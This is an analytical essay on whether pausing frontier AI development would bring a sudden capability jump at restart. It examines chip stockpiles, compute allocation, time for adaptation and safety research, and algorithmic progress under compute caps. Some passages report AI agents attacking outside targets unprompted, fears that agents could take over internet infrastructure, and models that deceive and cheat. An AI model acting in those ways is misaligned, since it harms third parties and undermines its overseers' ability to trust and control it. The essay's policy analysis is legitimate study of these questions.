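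Hurrying might not even remove the hardware overhang. With or without a pause, the chips become free to run copies of the model when training ends, about 116,000 in the invented company's case. According to the website, Altman's rush to build far more computing hardware after using the overhang argument in 2023 suggests that the argument was an excuse.

None of this shows that a restart would be slow. If there are thresholds, even a small catch-up that carried a model across one could be dangerous. The case for thresholds also rests mainly on analogies with evolution and industrialisation, which give only a rough idea of when a trained model would cross one. The objection is more persuasive as an argument against hurrying, because it means that fast development might not be gradual.

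The website also says that building stronger models as early as possible would not teach people to make them safe. Developers grow these systems by training and don't know how to make one reliably care about what its developers intend. Soares has argued that solving this takes serial effort, in which each step depends on the one before, so adding people cannot replace time. If he is right, a two-year halt would give researchers two years for that work, even if the company's score then went straight to 120.

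## The view that a slowdown gives adoption and defences time

A two-year halt helps safety researchers only if part of the delay remains after the restart, or if two years with unchanged models are more useful to them than two years with models that keep changing. If the invented company fully catches up at the restart, researchers face the stronger model on the same date as they would have without a halt. People who favour a slowdown tend to believe that both conditions hold. They also apply the argument to businesses learning to use AI and to the people who protect power grids and hospitals from attack.

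### From a few models to many

A dangerous ability appears first in a few expensive models and then gets cheaper. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, which came out in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. This implies that the cost fell about 3.2-fold a year, close to the invented company's rate from better methods and cheaper chips combined.

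In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the limited time before a dangerous AI ability becomes widespread an adaptation buffer. In her account, the buffer begins when there is a clear forecast of the ability, so people know what attackers will soon be able to do before attackers can do it. OpenAI had reported that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, so she concluded that the buffer for that ability had already begun.

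Toner offers the buffer as an alternative to keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands forever. She asks readers to imagine that building a nuclear weapon took less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that even ordinary nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Those controls had the advantage that nuclear material is hard to get.

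Toner describes two ways to lengthen a buffer. Developers can delay when an ability becomes widely available, for instance by waiting before they release a model for anyone to download, or testers can forecast the ability earlier. A halt at the frontier does neither for existing abilities, which still get cheaper on schedule if research and chip production continue. The halt helps by keeping new abilities from appearing while defenders prepare for the existing ones. This matters because Toner is pessimistic about a world in which several new threats arrive within a few years, together with economic and political turmoil.

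Suppose that every 10 points on the invented company's scale brings one new ability that needs defences, and that the available engineers take three years to build defences against each ability. Two abilities are already waiting. Over six years without a halt, six more appear and the engineers deal with two, leaving six without defences. The outcome after a two-year halt depends on s, the share recovered at the restart.

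| | New abilities in six years | Still without defences |
|---|---|---|
| No halt | 6 | 6 |
| Halt, nothing recovered (s = 0) | 4 | 4 |
| Halt, half recovered (s = ½) | 5 | 5 |
| Halt, everything recovered (s = 1) | 6 | 6 |

Partial catch-up removes only part of the benefit. Defences that engineers finish during the halt also stay useful afterwards. For example, a hospital that has installed backup power still has it when the score jumps.

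### What defenders can do

Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI ability that has spread to a given extent. They describe how harm arises in five steps: someone develops an ability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use does initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Adaptation can interrupt this sequence at any of the last three steps, through measures they call avoidance, defence and remedy respectively.

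One of their examples is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into giving up secrets. The company can avoid some attacks by making its employees' names and addresses harder to find. It can defend itself by training staff to recognise the emails and letting very few people open the most sensitive files. It can limit the damage from a theft by keeping some false documents on its servers, so that buyers can't trust the stolen files. None of these measures needs a better AI model, and most take time to plan, pay for and install.

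Bernardi and colleagues describe defending against AI risks as a repeating cycle. People identify and assess a risk, compare possible responses, then put the best ones in place and measure whether they work. Early information speeds up the cycle. For example, American research agencies funded work to protect infrastructure against AI that can find software flaws, and did so before such AI was widespread. If a new model arrives before the cycle is complete, the assessment may be out of date by the time the defence is ready. This is the best reason to think that a year is worth more for defence when AI capabilities are held fixed than when they keep advancing.

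### Adoption is slow anyway

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI changes society only as fast as people and institutions adopt it, which is much slower than laboratories improve it. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products and adopting them. They expect adoption to take decades, because organisations must change how they work and because caution and regulation slow the use of AI where mistakes have serious consequences.

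A business column in The National welcomes a slowdown for similar reasons. Companies have to connect models to their own data, redesign their work and teach employees to delegate. Most have barely started, and generative AI accounted for only 5.7% of working hours by August 2025. The columnist compares this to electricity, which existed well before manufacturers redesigned their factories around electric motors.

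This argument is easy to overstate, because a halt can shrink the deployment overhang without speeding up adoption. Suppose the invented company's customers, who use its model at a level of 70, improve by 10 points a year. After two years they reach 90 with or without a halt. The halt shrinks the overhang from 30 points to 10 only because the frontier stays at 100. Customers gain from the halt if a fixed model lets them adopt faster, which is plausible, since a firm that reorganises around one model wouldn't have to do it again six months later.

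Slow adoption can also be an argument against a slowdown, because a society that needs decades to absorb AI already has time to adjust. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is more reassuring about jobs than about misuse. Criminals don't have to reorganise a company or satisfy a regulator before they use a model, so they may adopt it much sooner than the institutions they attack.

### Time for safety research

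Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued for spending the time on the models themselves. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, called for companies to slow the improvement of AI capabilities without halting training. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that in July a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had attacked outside targets without being told to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

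Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers had no good use for the time. That year's models couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, and he compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Belrose makes a similar objection to an early pause. But Amodei thinks today's models do show the problems researchers need to study, so an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

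The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026) lists what Amodei wants companies to do with the extra time. They would work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what people intend, and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Amodei admits that researchers still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens there, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Companies would also test models for longer and run their own operations more carefully. Amodei partly blames incidents at Anthropic on its failure to filter out all the broken training environments, which a company with more time could check better.

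In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei again rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He instead proposed laws, including one that would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger new model to improve later ones.

Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he uses his group's model to estimate that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while research continued would set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates this setback. The estimates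 are uncertain, but they are far below the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

### Whether anyone would use the time

People may waste a slowdown. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei similarly complains that political institutions are slow, comparing them to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

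Companies might also waste the time a slowdown gives them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes developers can make AI safe, or how he would find out if he were wrong. Amodei wants outside evaluators to check what companies do, with nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised this, but Mowshowitz says neither has given the evaluators everything the promise implied.

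The best reply is that some of the work is already under way. A power company halfway through replacing its control systems could finish before the next model came out, though a halt wouldn't make a negligent company start. A slowdown helps less where nobody has started, so a government that wants one to improve defences should probably fund the defences first.

### Attackers get the same two years

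Attackers can spend a halt learning to use the models they already have. Toner concedes that someone might find a technique that suddenly makes widely available models much better at hacking. Cheaper training also helps attackers. A group with $1 million could train a model that scores 80 when the invented company's $100 million model scores 100. Two years later, with better methods and cheaper chips, the same budget would train a model that scores about 90. If the company had halted, defenders using its best model would be only about 10 points ahead, instead of about 30 without the halt.

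A halt therefore hurts defenders who rely on having stronger AI than the attackers, though it doesn't make the attackers any stronger, since they reach 90 either way. How much the lost lead matters depends on the threat. In computer security, defenders can use a strong model to find and repair flaws before weaker models can exploit them. In biology, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warn in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that attackers may have a lasting advantage, because AI can already design working viral genomes while protective equipment and other safeguards take a long time to develop and distribute. They argue that faster AI progress would leave defenders even less time. For this threat, a halt probably helps defenders more by preventing stronger design tools than it hurts them by preventing better defensive models.

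### A rush of adoption

The deployment overhang can also cause sudden change without any new model. If the invented company's customers learned within a year to use everything its model could do, they would go from 70 to 100, as much as the frontier normally gains in three years. A halt could make such rapid adoption more likely. After two years of normal chip purchases, the company could run 16 times as many copies of its model, and with no better model to sell, it would have good reason to find uses for them. Rules that shift computing capacity from training to customers would let it run even more copies.

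The effects of automation might be hard to reverse. Bernardi and colleagues warn that major disruption of the labour market could cause mass discontent and instability, which would be harder to deal with than the early stages of automation.

Existing models' unused ability is there whether or not developers pause, and without a pause, a rush to adopt them could coincide with the arrival of stronger models. During a pause, governments can at least observe how a known model affects the first firms to adopt it and prepare for the same effects elsewhere, though this helps less if most firms adopt at once.

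### Defences that don't fit the next model

Lessons from one kind of model may not apply to the next. Amodei's comparison with bacteria raises this problem for his own proposal. If the models of 2023 were too simple to teach researchers much about those of 2026, the models of 2026 may be poor guides to AI far beyond human ability. He would answer that today's models already deceive and cheat, so researchers can study the behaviour that worries them. Lifland doubts that this is enough. He expects that learning with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI will take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks such a slowdown would probably require an international agreement.

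Toner similarly limits her own argument. She writes that people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools in the wrong hands but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work with such machines.

Defences that act late in the chain of harm should carry over best to models built after the pause. Spare generators and stockpiles of protective equipment work the same way whatever kind of model causes the emergency. Methods for reading a model's internal workings, or for detecting when it cheats, depend much more on how developers built it. For these methods, how scaling restarts matters as well as how long the pause lasts, because a jump in capability leaves researchers no intermediate model on which to find and fix the methods that fail.

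## Does computing capacity pile up while capability stalls?

The size of a jump at the restart depends partly on how many chips developers can put into one training run at short notice. Some chips may be idle because they are waiting for power, repairs or a user, but companies try to have as few of these as possible because idle chips waste money. Far more are busy with other work, such as answering customers' requests or running experiments. These chips would be just as useful for training as idle ones, if whoever is using them is willing to give up the other work.

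The years between GPT-4 and GPT-5 are only a partial test, because nobody had paused and models kept improving. But the training runs behind the best models grew fairly little while the world's stock of AI chips grew enormously.

### Training runs from GPT-4 to GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Leaked figures suggest the company trained it on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to the AI news site Transformer. Each earlier model in the series had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. If GPT-5 had followed that pattern, it would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP.

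GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. tmychow finds in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* that it performed about as well as that increase would predict. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Lockwood notes in *GPT 4.5* that, according to OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, the company had to spread the run over several clusters because no single cluster had enough chips.

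GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that training compute for the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, it would have grown 34-fold in the two and a half years after GPT-4. But most of the best models of that period used less than three times GPT-4's compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). A few models used more, but they were not clearly better than their rivals.

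Epoch's explanation starts with reinforcement learning on reasoning. Developers had typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for all later training. From about September 2024, the new methods made later training so productive that a developer could get the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch's illustration, the cost of pretraining a model fell from $200 million to $20 million, while later training still cost $2 million.

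That makes a smaller run attractive, but OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and got a better result. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time. The methods needed a lot of testing, which is slower and more expensive on a large model, and they needed practice problems that nobody had written yet. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding.

Chips were scarce too. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 at the start of 2025 and that a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000, and probably more. The company would have had to use about half its chips for three months, which he called "pretty irresponsible". Simply multiplying GPT-4's run by 100 would take about 800,000 H100s, more than OpenAI had.

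### Chips sold in the same years

Epoch AI counts chips in H100 equivalents, so a chip that can do 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations a second as an H100 counts as 2.3. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that these are specifications on paper and that real performance can differ. Epoch AI's quarterly sales figures add up to about 0.4 million H100 equivalents by the end of March 2023, the month of GPT-4's release. The total was about 16 million by the end of September 2025, just after GPT-5's release, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

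That is a 40-fold increase, which is probably too high because the list omits chips sold before 2022 and some designers' early sales. Epoch's own growth rate of 3.3-fold a year gives an increase of about 20-fold. Either figure is several times the growth in training compute for most of the best models.

OpenAI's AI computing capacity grew faster than the world's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts it at 103,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million by then and Anthropic about 1.2 million, with wide margins of error.

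The buildup has continued, though its growth has slowed. The capacity that chip companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, more than all the sales Epoch lists for 2022 and 2023 together.

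Some of these chips were idle. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, but Epoch estimates that only 12 to 16 million were running, depending on whether installation takes two quarters or one. The other 4 to 8 million were in transit or waiting in unfinished data centres. This backlog is a poor guide to what would accumulate during a pause, because chips bought early in a two-year pause would be running long before it ended.

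### What the chips were doing

OpenAI's 2024 spending gives the best view of how a leading developer divides its compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development that year and about $2 billion on inference. The estimates draw on documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. Only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest of the research and development money paid for experiments, generating training data and models that OpenAI never released.

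In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain and Cheryl Wu put final runs at 9.6% of research compute spending for OpenAI, 12.3% for the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% for its competitor MiniMax. They add that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, since chips sit idle between runs, jobs fail and engineers stop to look for bugs. So even in a busy research fleet some chips are idle at any moment, and spending overstates how much computation the experiments do.

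This helps explain how OpenAI's stock of chips could grow so much while the training run for its flagship model shrank. OpenAI was using chips that might have trained a much larger GPT-5 to run experiments and serve users. Its spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and inference took about half of its compute in 2025.

Epoch estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's operating AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. The rest ran smaller companies' models, recommendation systems for social media and advertising, and other workloads. Some of that capacity can change hands quickly. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100 equivalents.

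### How far one run could grow without new chips

Even at OpenAI's 10%, a developer that stopped all other research could make its largest run less than ten times as large, because the 10% is an average over a year and a run doesn't last all year. If a four-month run uses a tenth of the year's research compute, it occupies 30% of the research chips while it lasts. Giving it the other 70% makes it only 3.3 times as large.

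Suppose the invented company from earlier sections has 300,000 chips and uses half of them to serve customers. Of the 150,000 research chips, 30,000 are used for its largest training run, 105,000 are running experiments and 15,000 are idle. The training run lasts 100 days, so two a year would use about 11% of the company's research capacity, similar to OpenAI's share. As before, a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points of capability.

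| Chips in the largest run | Number | Growth of the run | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present run | 30,000 | – | – |
| Adding the idle chips | 45,000 | 1.5-fold | 2 points |
| Adding two-thirds of the chips for experiments | 115,000 | 3.8-fold | 6 points |
| Adding a third of the chips for customers | 165,000 | 5.5-fold | 7 points |

So within months, and without any new chips, the company could train a model with 5.5 times as much compute as its largest run. Training for 200 days instead of 100 would raise that to 11 times. Idle chips contribute very little to this increase, since a company with none could still make its largest run five times as large.

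If a company kept buying chips at the normal rate during a two-year halt and divided its fleet as before, its largest training run could then grow 16-fold, adding the 12 points calculated earlier. If it also moved chips over from experiments and customers, the run could grow 88-fold and add 19 points. Only 12 of those points would come from the halt, because the company could have gained the other 7 at any time by neglecting its customers and research. But it may be much more willing to do that when every rival is starting a large run in the same week.

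OpenAI's figures suggest that the room can be larger in practice. Half of its fleet at the end of 2025 was about 870,000 H100 equivalents, 9 to 22 times the number of chips that Epoch estimates were used in GPT-4.5's training run. In principle, OpenAI could have greatly exceeded its largest known run without taking any chips away from customers.

### What keeps the run smaller

Chips training the same model must constantly exchange results, which works best at a single site. According to Epoch AI's list, the largest site OpenAI used at the end of 2025 was Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Atlanta, with about 370,000 H100 equivalents, some of which Microsoft used itself. That is 4 to 9 times the chips used to train GPT-4.5, instead of 9 to 22 times. A developer can connect several sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, but loses some efficiency. If the invented company lost a fifth of its speed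 by doing this, its 5.5-fold run would shrink to 4.4-fold.

This limit is getting weaker. The largest single site grew from 100,000 H100 equivalents in September 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026, doubling about every seven months. A pause that capped training runs but let construction continue would leave developers with much larger sites than they had ever used for training.

The need to serve customers is another obstacle. OpenAI's revenue in 2024 was about twice what it spent on inference. If the invented company has the same ratio of revenue to inference spending and pays $2 an hour per chip, taking 50,000 chips from customers for 100 days costs it about $480 million in sales. It may also break contracts that guarantee a level of service, and some customers won't come back. In a general restart, though, its rivals would be diverting chips too, so customers would have fewer places to go.

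Contracts would also keep labs from using some existing chips as soon as a pause ended. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but about half of that served its cloud business, which includes outside customers. DeepMind couldn't simply take those chips back on the day the pause ended. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so they could get extra chips from outside only if a cloud company had some to spare.

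Experiments are the easiest work to interrupt, but stopping them for a few months delays the methods the next model needs. Developers also use smaller experiments to check a method before committing to a long, expensive run. A company that skipped these checks might start its 5.5-fold run quickly but waste much of the compute.

### The shortage of 2026

By the spring of 2026, spare chips were hard to find. OpenAI cut back its video generator Sora to free compute for its main services, and users of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, hit their usage limits sooner than expected. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026) reported that the price of renting Nvidia chips had recently risen by about 48%. Epoch's figure for the year to May was about 30%.

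Demand for computing has grown faster than supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens the world's chips can produce with a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year, while the number that companies process seems to grow about tenfold. Epoch cautions that this comparison is rough, because nobody outside the companies knows how much of the growth comes from small models.

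More chips could not arrive quickly. Power connections were slow and memory was scarce. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, was near maximum output, according to PC Gamer's *'The compute bottleneck is massively under appreciated' says Google AI Studio lead*. Logan Kilpatrick, the Google AI Studio lead, guessed that the gap between supply and demand was growing by a "single digit %" every day. Even 1% a day would multiply the gap almost 40-fold in a year, so his guess is better evidence of the mood at Google than of the size of the shortage.

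The shortage is good evidence that there was no large stock of idle chips. If many chips had been unused, their owners would have rented them out, and prices would not have risen by 30% or more.

The shortage is much weaker evidence against a jump, since developers can still reassign busy chips, as OpenAI did when it cut back Sora. The shortage only makes this more expensive, because developers lose more revenue for each chip they move to training. Anthropic also encouraged customers to shift their work to quieter hours, which suggests that some of its capacity was still free for part of the day.

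The shortage also happened while models were improving fast. Much of the new demand came from coding agents, which became popular because better models made them useful. During a pause the models would stay the same, so demand might grow more slowly while chips kept arriving. According to Epoch AI, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If demand for agents only doubled in such a year, more than half of the capacity would be free by the end, but if demand kept growing tenfold, customers would use all of it. The outcome depends on how much unused ability people still find in existing models, and we can't infer that from a year of rapid progress.

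Second Thoughts describes the shortage as the end of an earlier overhang. Before ChatGPT, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to making AI chips. The essay claims that the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch's figure of 3.3-fold a year, which implies growth of between 100- and 200-fold. Even if the smaller figure is right, the industry could expand quickly because it had factories to convert, and once they are all busy with AI, the next expansion has to wait for new ones.

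### Longer waits for more compute

Epoch AI's best guess, in an earlier essay on lead times, is that every tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using the result.

| What the developer has to do | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
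| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Investors also want to see what one expansion earns before they pay for the next, so longer waits slow the growth of spending. On the earlier trend, a developer would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, and Epoch thinks lead times push this back to about 2035. The estimate is rough, since xAI built the first part of Colossus in 122 days when one to two years is normal, and Epoch accepts that the true effect per tenfold increase may be only a few months.

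Because of long lead times, any growth in training runs in the first few months after a restart has to come from chips already in place. A developer that decides on the first day to build a larger data centre won't use it for a year or more. This makes it more important to reassign existing chips to training, which Epoch expected developers to do even without a pause. Epoch thought training runs might keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two after growth in the total stock of chips had slowed, because developers could give training a larger share.

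Lead times also determine how much compute still arrives from orders placed before a pause. If installed compute triples every year, the projects already under way will triple the stock if they take one year, or increase it ninefold if they take two. Owners can cancel projects, but a company that has paid for most of a data centre has good reason to finish it.

### Measurements that would settle it

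The training compute of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, would help show how quickly a developer can move computing capacity from other uses to training. A year earlier, Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, and that training compute "could come back with a vengeance" because construction had continued in the meantime. If the run was ten or twenty times as large as GPT-4.5's, the capacity moved quickly once OpenAI wanted it. A run of about the same size would suggest that the obstacles to moving it are larger than the fleet figures imply.

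Developers' own records could answer most of the remaining questions. The software that assigns jobs to chips records how many are idle, how many serve customers, and how many work on experiments or final runs. Outside auditors could publish the totals without revealing what the experiments were about. They could also report the largest number of chips a developer has ever used for one job, how much speed it lost by spreading the job across sites, and how many chips its contracts would let it take back within 30 or 90 days. A trial would be better than any of these numbers, and a developer could run one by moving half of its research chips to a single test run for a week and recording how long the chips took to reach normal efficiency.

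Outsiders can count chips more easily than they can tell what the chips are being used for. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite images and building permits to track 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. This would show whether construction continued during a pause, but a data centre used to train models looks much the same from above as one used to answer users' questions.

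Chip rental prices would fill part of that gap. If prices fell during a pause while new data centres kept opening, underused chips would be accumulating, and a developer could rent them cheaply for its first large training run after the pause. If prices stayed high, customers would be using the new chips, and the size of that run would depend on how many customers the developer was willing to turn away.

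## Do research ideas pile up without larger training runs?

A developer that stockpiles chips during a pause may also develop better ways of using them. Of the hypothetical company's 20-point jump after a two-year halt, 8 points came from methods its researchers found during the halt. This assumes they can find and recognise good methods without training anything larger than before.

### Effective compute

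Algorithmic progress means that reaching a given level of performance takes less and less training compute. If a model of some fixed quality takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train one year and 4 × 10²³ the next, methods have become 2.5 times as efficient. Multiplying this efficiency by physical compute gives effective compute:

effective compute = A × C

C is the number of FLOP used in the training run, and A is the efficiency of the methods relative to those of a chosen starting date. When the hypothetical company's pause begins, A is 1 and C is 10²⁶. After two years, A is 6.25 and the company has enough chips to make C 16 times as large, so its effective compute (A × C) can be 10²⁸, 100 times the original figure.

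A law that limits the size of training runs doesn't stop the company from using a new method as soon as it finds one. The company could train another model with 10²⁶ FLOP that scores 108 before the pause ends, leaving only 12 points to gain at the restart. So methods pile up only if the pause also bans their use, or if they don't work well until training runs get larger.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of A's growth rate, ranging from 1.5-fold a year for pretraining in small runs to tenfold a year for all stages of training together. But most of these estimates come from years when training runs were also growing, so they can't directly show what would happen if the runs stopped growing.

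### What 36 innovations cost

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined how much compute researchers used to develop new methods. He catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both were among the best openly available models when they were released, and their developers had described the training in detail. For each innovation, he added up the compute used to train every model for the original paper.

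| Innovation | What it does | FLOP in the original paper |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | The network design behind today's language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| ZeRO (2019) | Divides a large model's memory among many chips | negligible |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Does one of the Transformer's calculations faster | 6 × 10²⁰ |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | Divide compute between parameters and training text | 1 × 10²³ |
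| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 4 × 10²³ |

A quarter of the innovations took almost no FLOP. Most of these are faster ways to do the same calculation, so researchers only had to check that they ran properly. Some still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, for example, used the equivalent of about 50 H100 chips.

Barnett then calculated that about half of the innovations would have fitted under a cap equal to the compute that trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and about half under a limit of eight H100 chips. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He thinks the calculation even overstates the effect of a cap, because researchers with little compute would run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones sooner.

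Half of the innovations overall took more compute than training GPT-2, but all eight from 2024 did. Excluding innovations that took almost no compute, Barnett finds that compute per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP.

Even so, a cap at today's frontier would restrict this research very little. The most compute-intensive innovation in the catalogue used less than 1/250 of the hypothetical company's 10²⁶ FLOP. At Barnett's growth rate, the compute used for the median innovation wouldn't reach 10²⁶ FLOP until about 2033.

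Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments and much of the later work of checking that a method still helps in a large model. These could account for most of the compute used in research. The invented company has 105,000 chips running experiments, which in theory can do about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year, enough for more than 3,000 projects as large as the one behind multi-token prediction. Since no developer finds thousands of useful methods a year, most of the company's experimental compute probably goes to failures, large tests and work on later stages of training.

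### Discovery that depends on compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* treats the total amount of experimental compute as what drives discovery. Its model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Y is an AI system's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The function F converts effective compute into a time horizon. E is experimental compute, λ is how strongly extra experiments speed up discovery, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find as methods improve. The second equation has no term for researchers because of the model's assumption that compute, not staff, limits progress.

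In the long run, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If all compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast. In a version that adds researchers and lets their number keep growing, its growth still slows by about 45%.

To estimate how much methods have improved, the paper compares models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, which use nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute. This shows how much the time horizon rises with compute alone. The paper attributes the rest of the historical rise to algorithmic progress, which it estimates at about 3.5-fold a year. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold, so the agreement with earlier estimates of about 3-fold is only weak evidence that they are right.

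The paper then uses OpenAI's projections of its own spending, in which compute growth slows around 2028. Under those projections, AI systems would complete half of all one-month tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 if compute stayed on trend. Both dates are based on time horizons that doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025, so the four-year difference is more useful than the dates.

For a pause, the model makes a great deal depend on whether developers can keep buying chips. If a law limits only the size of a training run, E keeps growing and methods improve as fast as before. If the company can't add any chips, E stays constant, and after t years methods have improved by a factor of

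(1 + βgt)^(1/β)

where g is the rate of improvement at the start. For the invented company g is about 0.92, and if λ is 1, β is about 1.5. Its methods would then improve 2.4-fold in two years instead of 6.25-fold.

Barnett's results make a freeze on chips look less damaging, because half of the innovations he studied could have been developed on just eight chips. But his count leaves out the work of finding out what to test, which the second equation includes. The two studies largely agree that if a pause capped single runs while chips kept arriving, research would continue at nearly its usual speed.

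### Methods that work better in larger runs

Neither study separates methods that help equally in training runs of every size from those that help more in larger runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to separate them in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from an earlier estimate that methods for pretraining language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They replaced parts of a small Transformer with older versions and measured how much more compute it needed to predict text equally well. Most of the changes had each improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two.

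All the changes together, including the move to the Transformer from an older design called the LSTM, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with generous allowances for innovations left out of the tests, the total efficiency gain was less than 100 times.

They then trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 7.9-fold at one level of accuracy to 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolating their curves gives an advantage of about 77-fold for the training runs of 2017 and 352-fold for those of 2023. The 2023 figure assumes that developers divide compute between parameters and text by an outdated rule. Correcting that rule, as the Chinchilla scaling laws did, gives a further 3.7-fold gain.

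Gundlach and colleagues call such changes scale-dependent. Including the smaller improvements, the total improvement for 2023 is 3,360-fold. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

These are long extrapolations. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the final experiments ran on eight chips for three days. If the difference between the slopes of the two curves were a quarter smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to about 36,000. The general finding is more robust than the totals, since the two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain. The study also stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning on reasoning became important.

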